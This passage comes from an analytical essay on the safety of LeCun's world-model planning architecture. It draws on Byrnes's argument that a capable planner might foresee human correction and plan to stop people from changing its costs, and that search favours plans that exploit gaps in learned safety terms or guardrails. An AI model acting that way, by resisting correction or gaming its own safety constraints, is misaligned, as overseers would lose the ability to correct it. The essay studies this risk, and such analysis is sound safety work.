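People then have to notice the missing boxes and change the cost. In LeCun's design they would have to do this between versions of the system, because the paper, as Byrnes quotes it, rules out changing the intrinsic cost, whether through learning or from outside. Byrnes worries that a capable planner would also foresee the correction. If the agent predicts that people will turn off its film of strange textures, a plan that stops them has a lower cost. People who supervise weaker systems don't face this problem, so success with those systems is limited evidence about stronger ones.

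LeCun's comparison with aircraft fits accidental faults better than faults that an optimizer selects. Engineers made flying safe by investigating failures and fixing their causes, and AI developers can do much the same. But cracks in a wing don't tend to form where inspectors are least likely to look, whereas a planner's search favors the plans that its safety terms fail to penalize.

A planner that considers fewer plans is less likely to find one that exploits errors in its world model or cost function. Turner points out that people usually consider about three plans, not all possible ones. Shah replied that a short list isn't safe in itself, because it matters how the agent came up with the three. Plans from a source trained on ordinary human behavior will mostly be ordinary, but if an earlier search produced them, the selection for exploiting errors has already happened in that search,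 where it is harder to see.

A quantilizer makes this kind of limit precise, but like any method that keeps plans close to familiar behavior, it gives up some capability. According to Park, LeCun said in Seoul that future robots must be able to do things they have never been trained to do. A learned cost is least reliable for plans to do such things. A developer who limits the search may also lose business to one who doesn't. Turner disputes that unlimited search is an advantage and thinks it mostly wastes computation.

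LeCun's own answer is hard-coded limits, which work best when they concern something a sensor can measure directly. A cap on motor force that acts on the motor itself holds whatever the world model predicts. A guardrail inside the planner's objective is weaker, because LeCun's formula adds it to the task cost. If a predicted collision adds 5 to the total but the route through it lowers the task cost by 6, the planner chooses that route.

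If designers raised the collision penalty to a million and the planner weighed outcomes by their probability, even a one-in-100,000 chance of a collision would add 10 to the cost, and the robot might not move at all. Designers could instead forbid any plan whose predicted collision risk exceeds a set level, but the planner would still search among the permitted plans, including those whose risk the model underestimates.

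The harms people worry about most in a very capable agent, such as deception or a gradual loss of human control, are even harder to limit with guardrails. Nobody knows how to write a rule that detects these harms from sensor readings, so a guardrail against them would need a learned network, and Byrnes's argument applies to that network too.

### How little field evidence exists

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs. The company is building world models for industry, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. According to the investor newsletter *TECH-EXTRA*, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in 2026, a few weeks after World Labs, which also develops world models, raised $1 billion. The newsletter adds that neither company sells a mature product.

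The products that exist elsewhere mostly do not test the argument. In June, Fortune (2026) described the near-term uses of world models as less apparent than those of AI coding tools. Its examples included Overworld, a startup whose game scenes adapt as a character moves through them, and Causal Labs, which is working on weather prediction. World models used for these purposes can be wrong, but search does not exploit their errors unless a planner uses them to choose actions.

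The closest thing to field evidence is V-JEPA 2's planning on real robot arms in two laboratories. That system has no cost term for human welfare and no trained critic, so its planner could not have exploited either.
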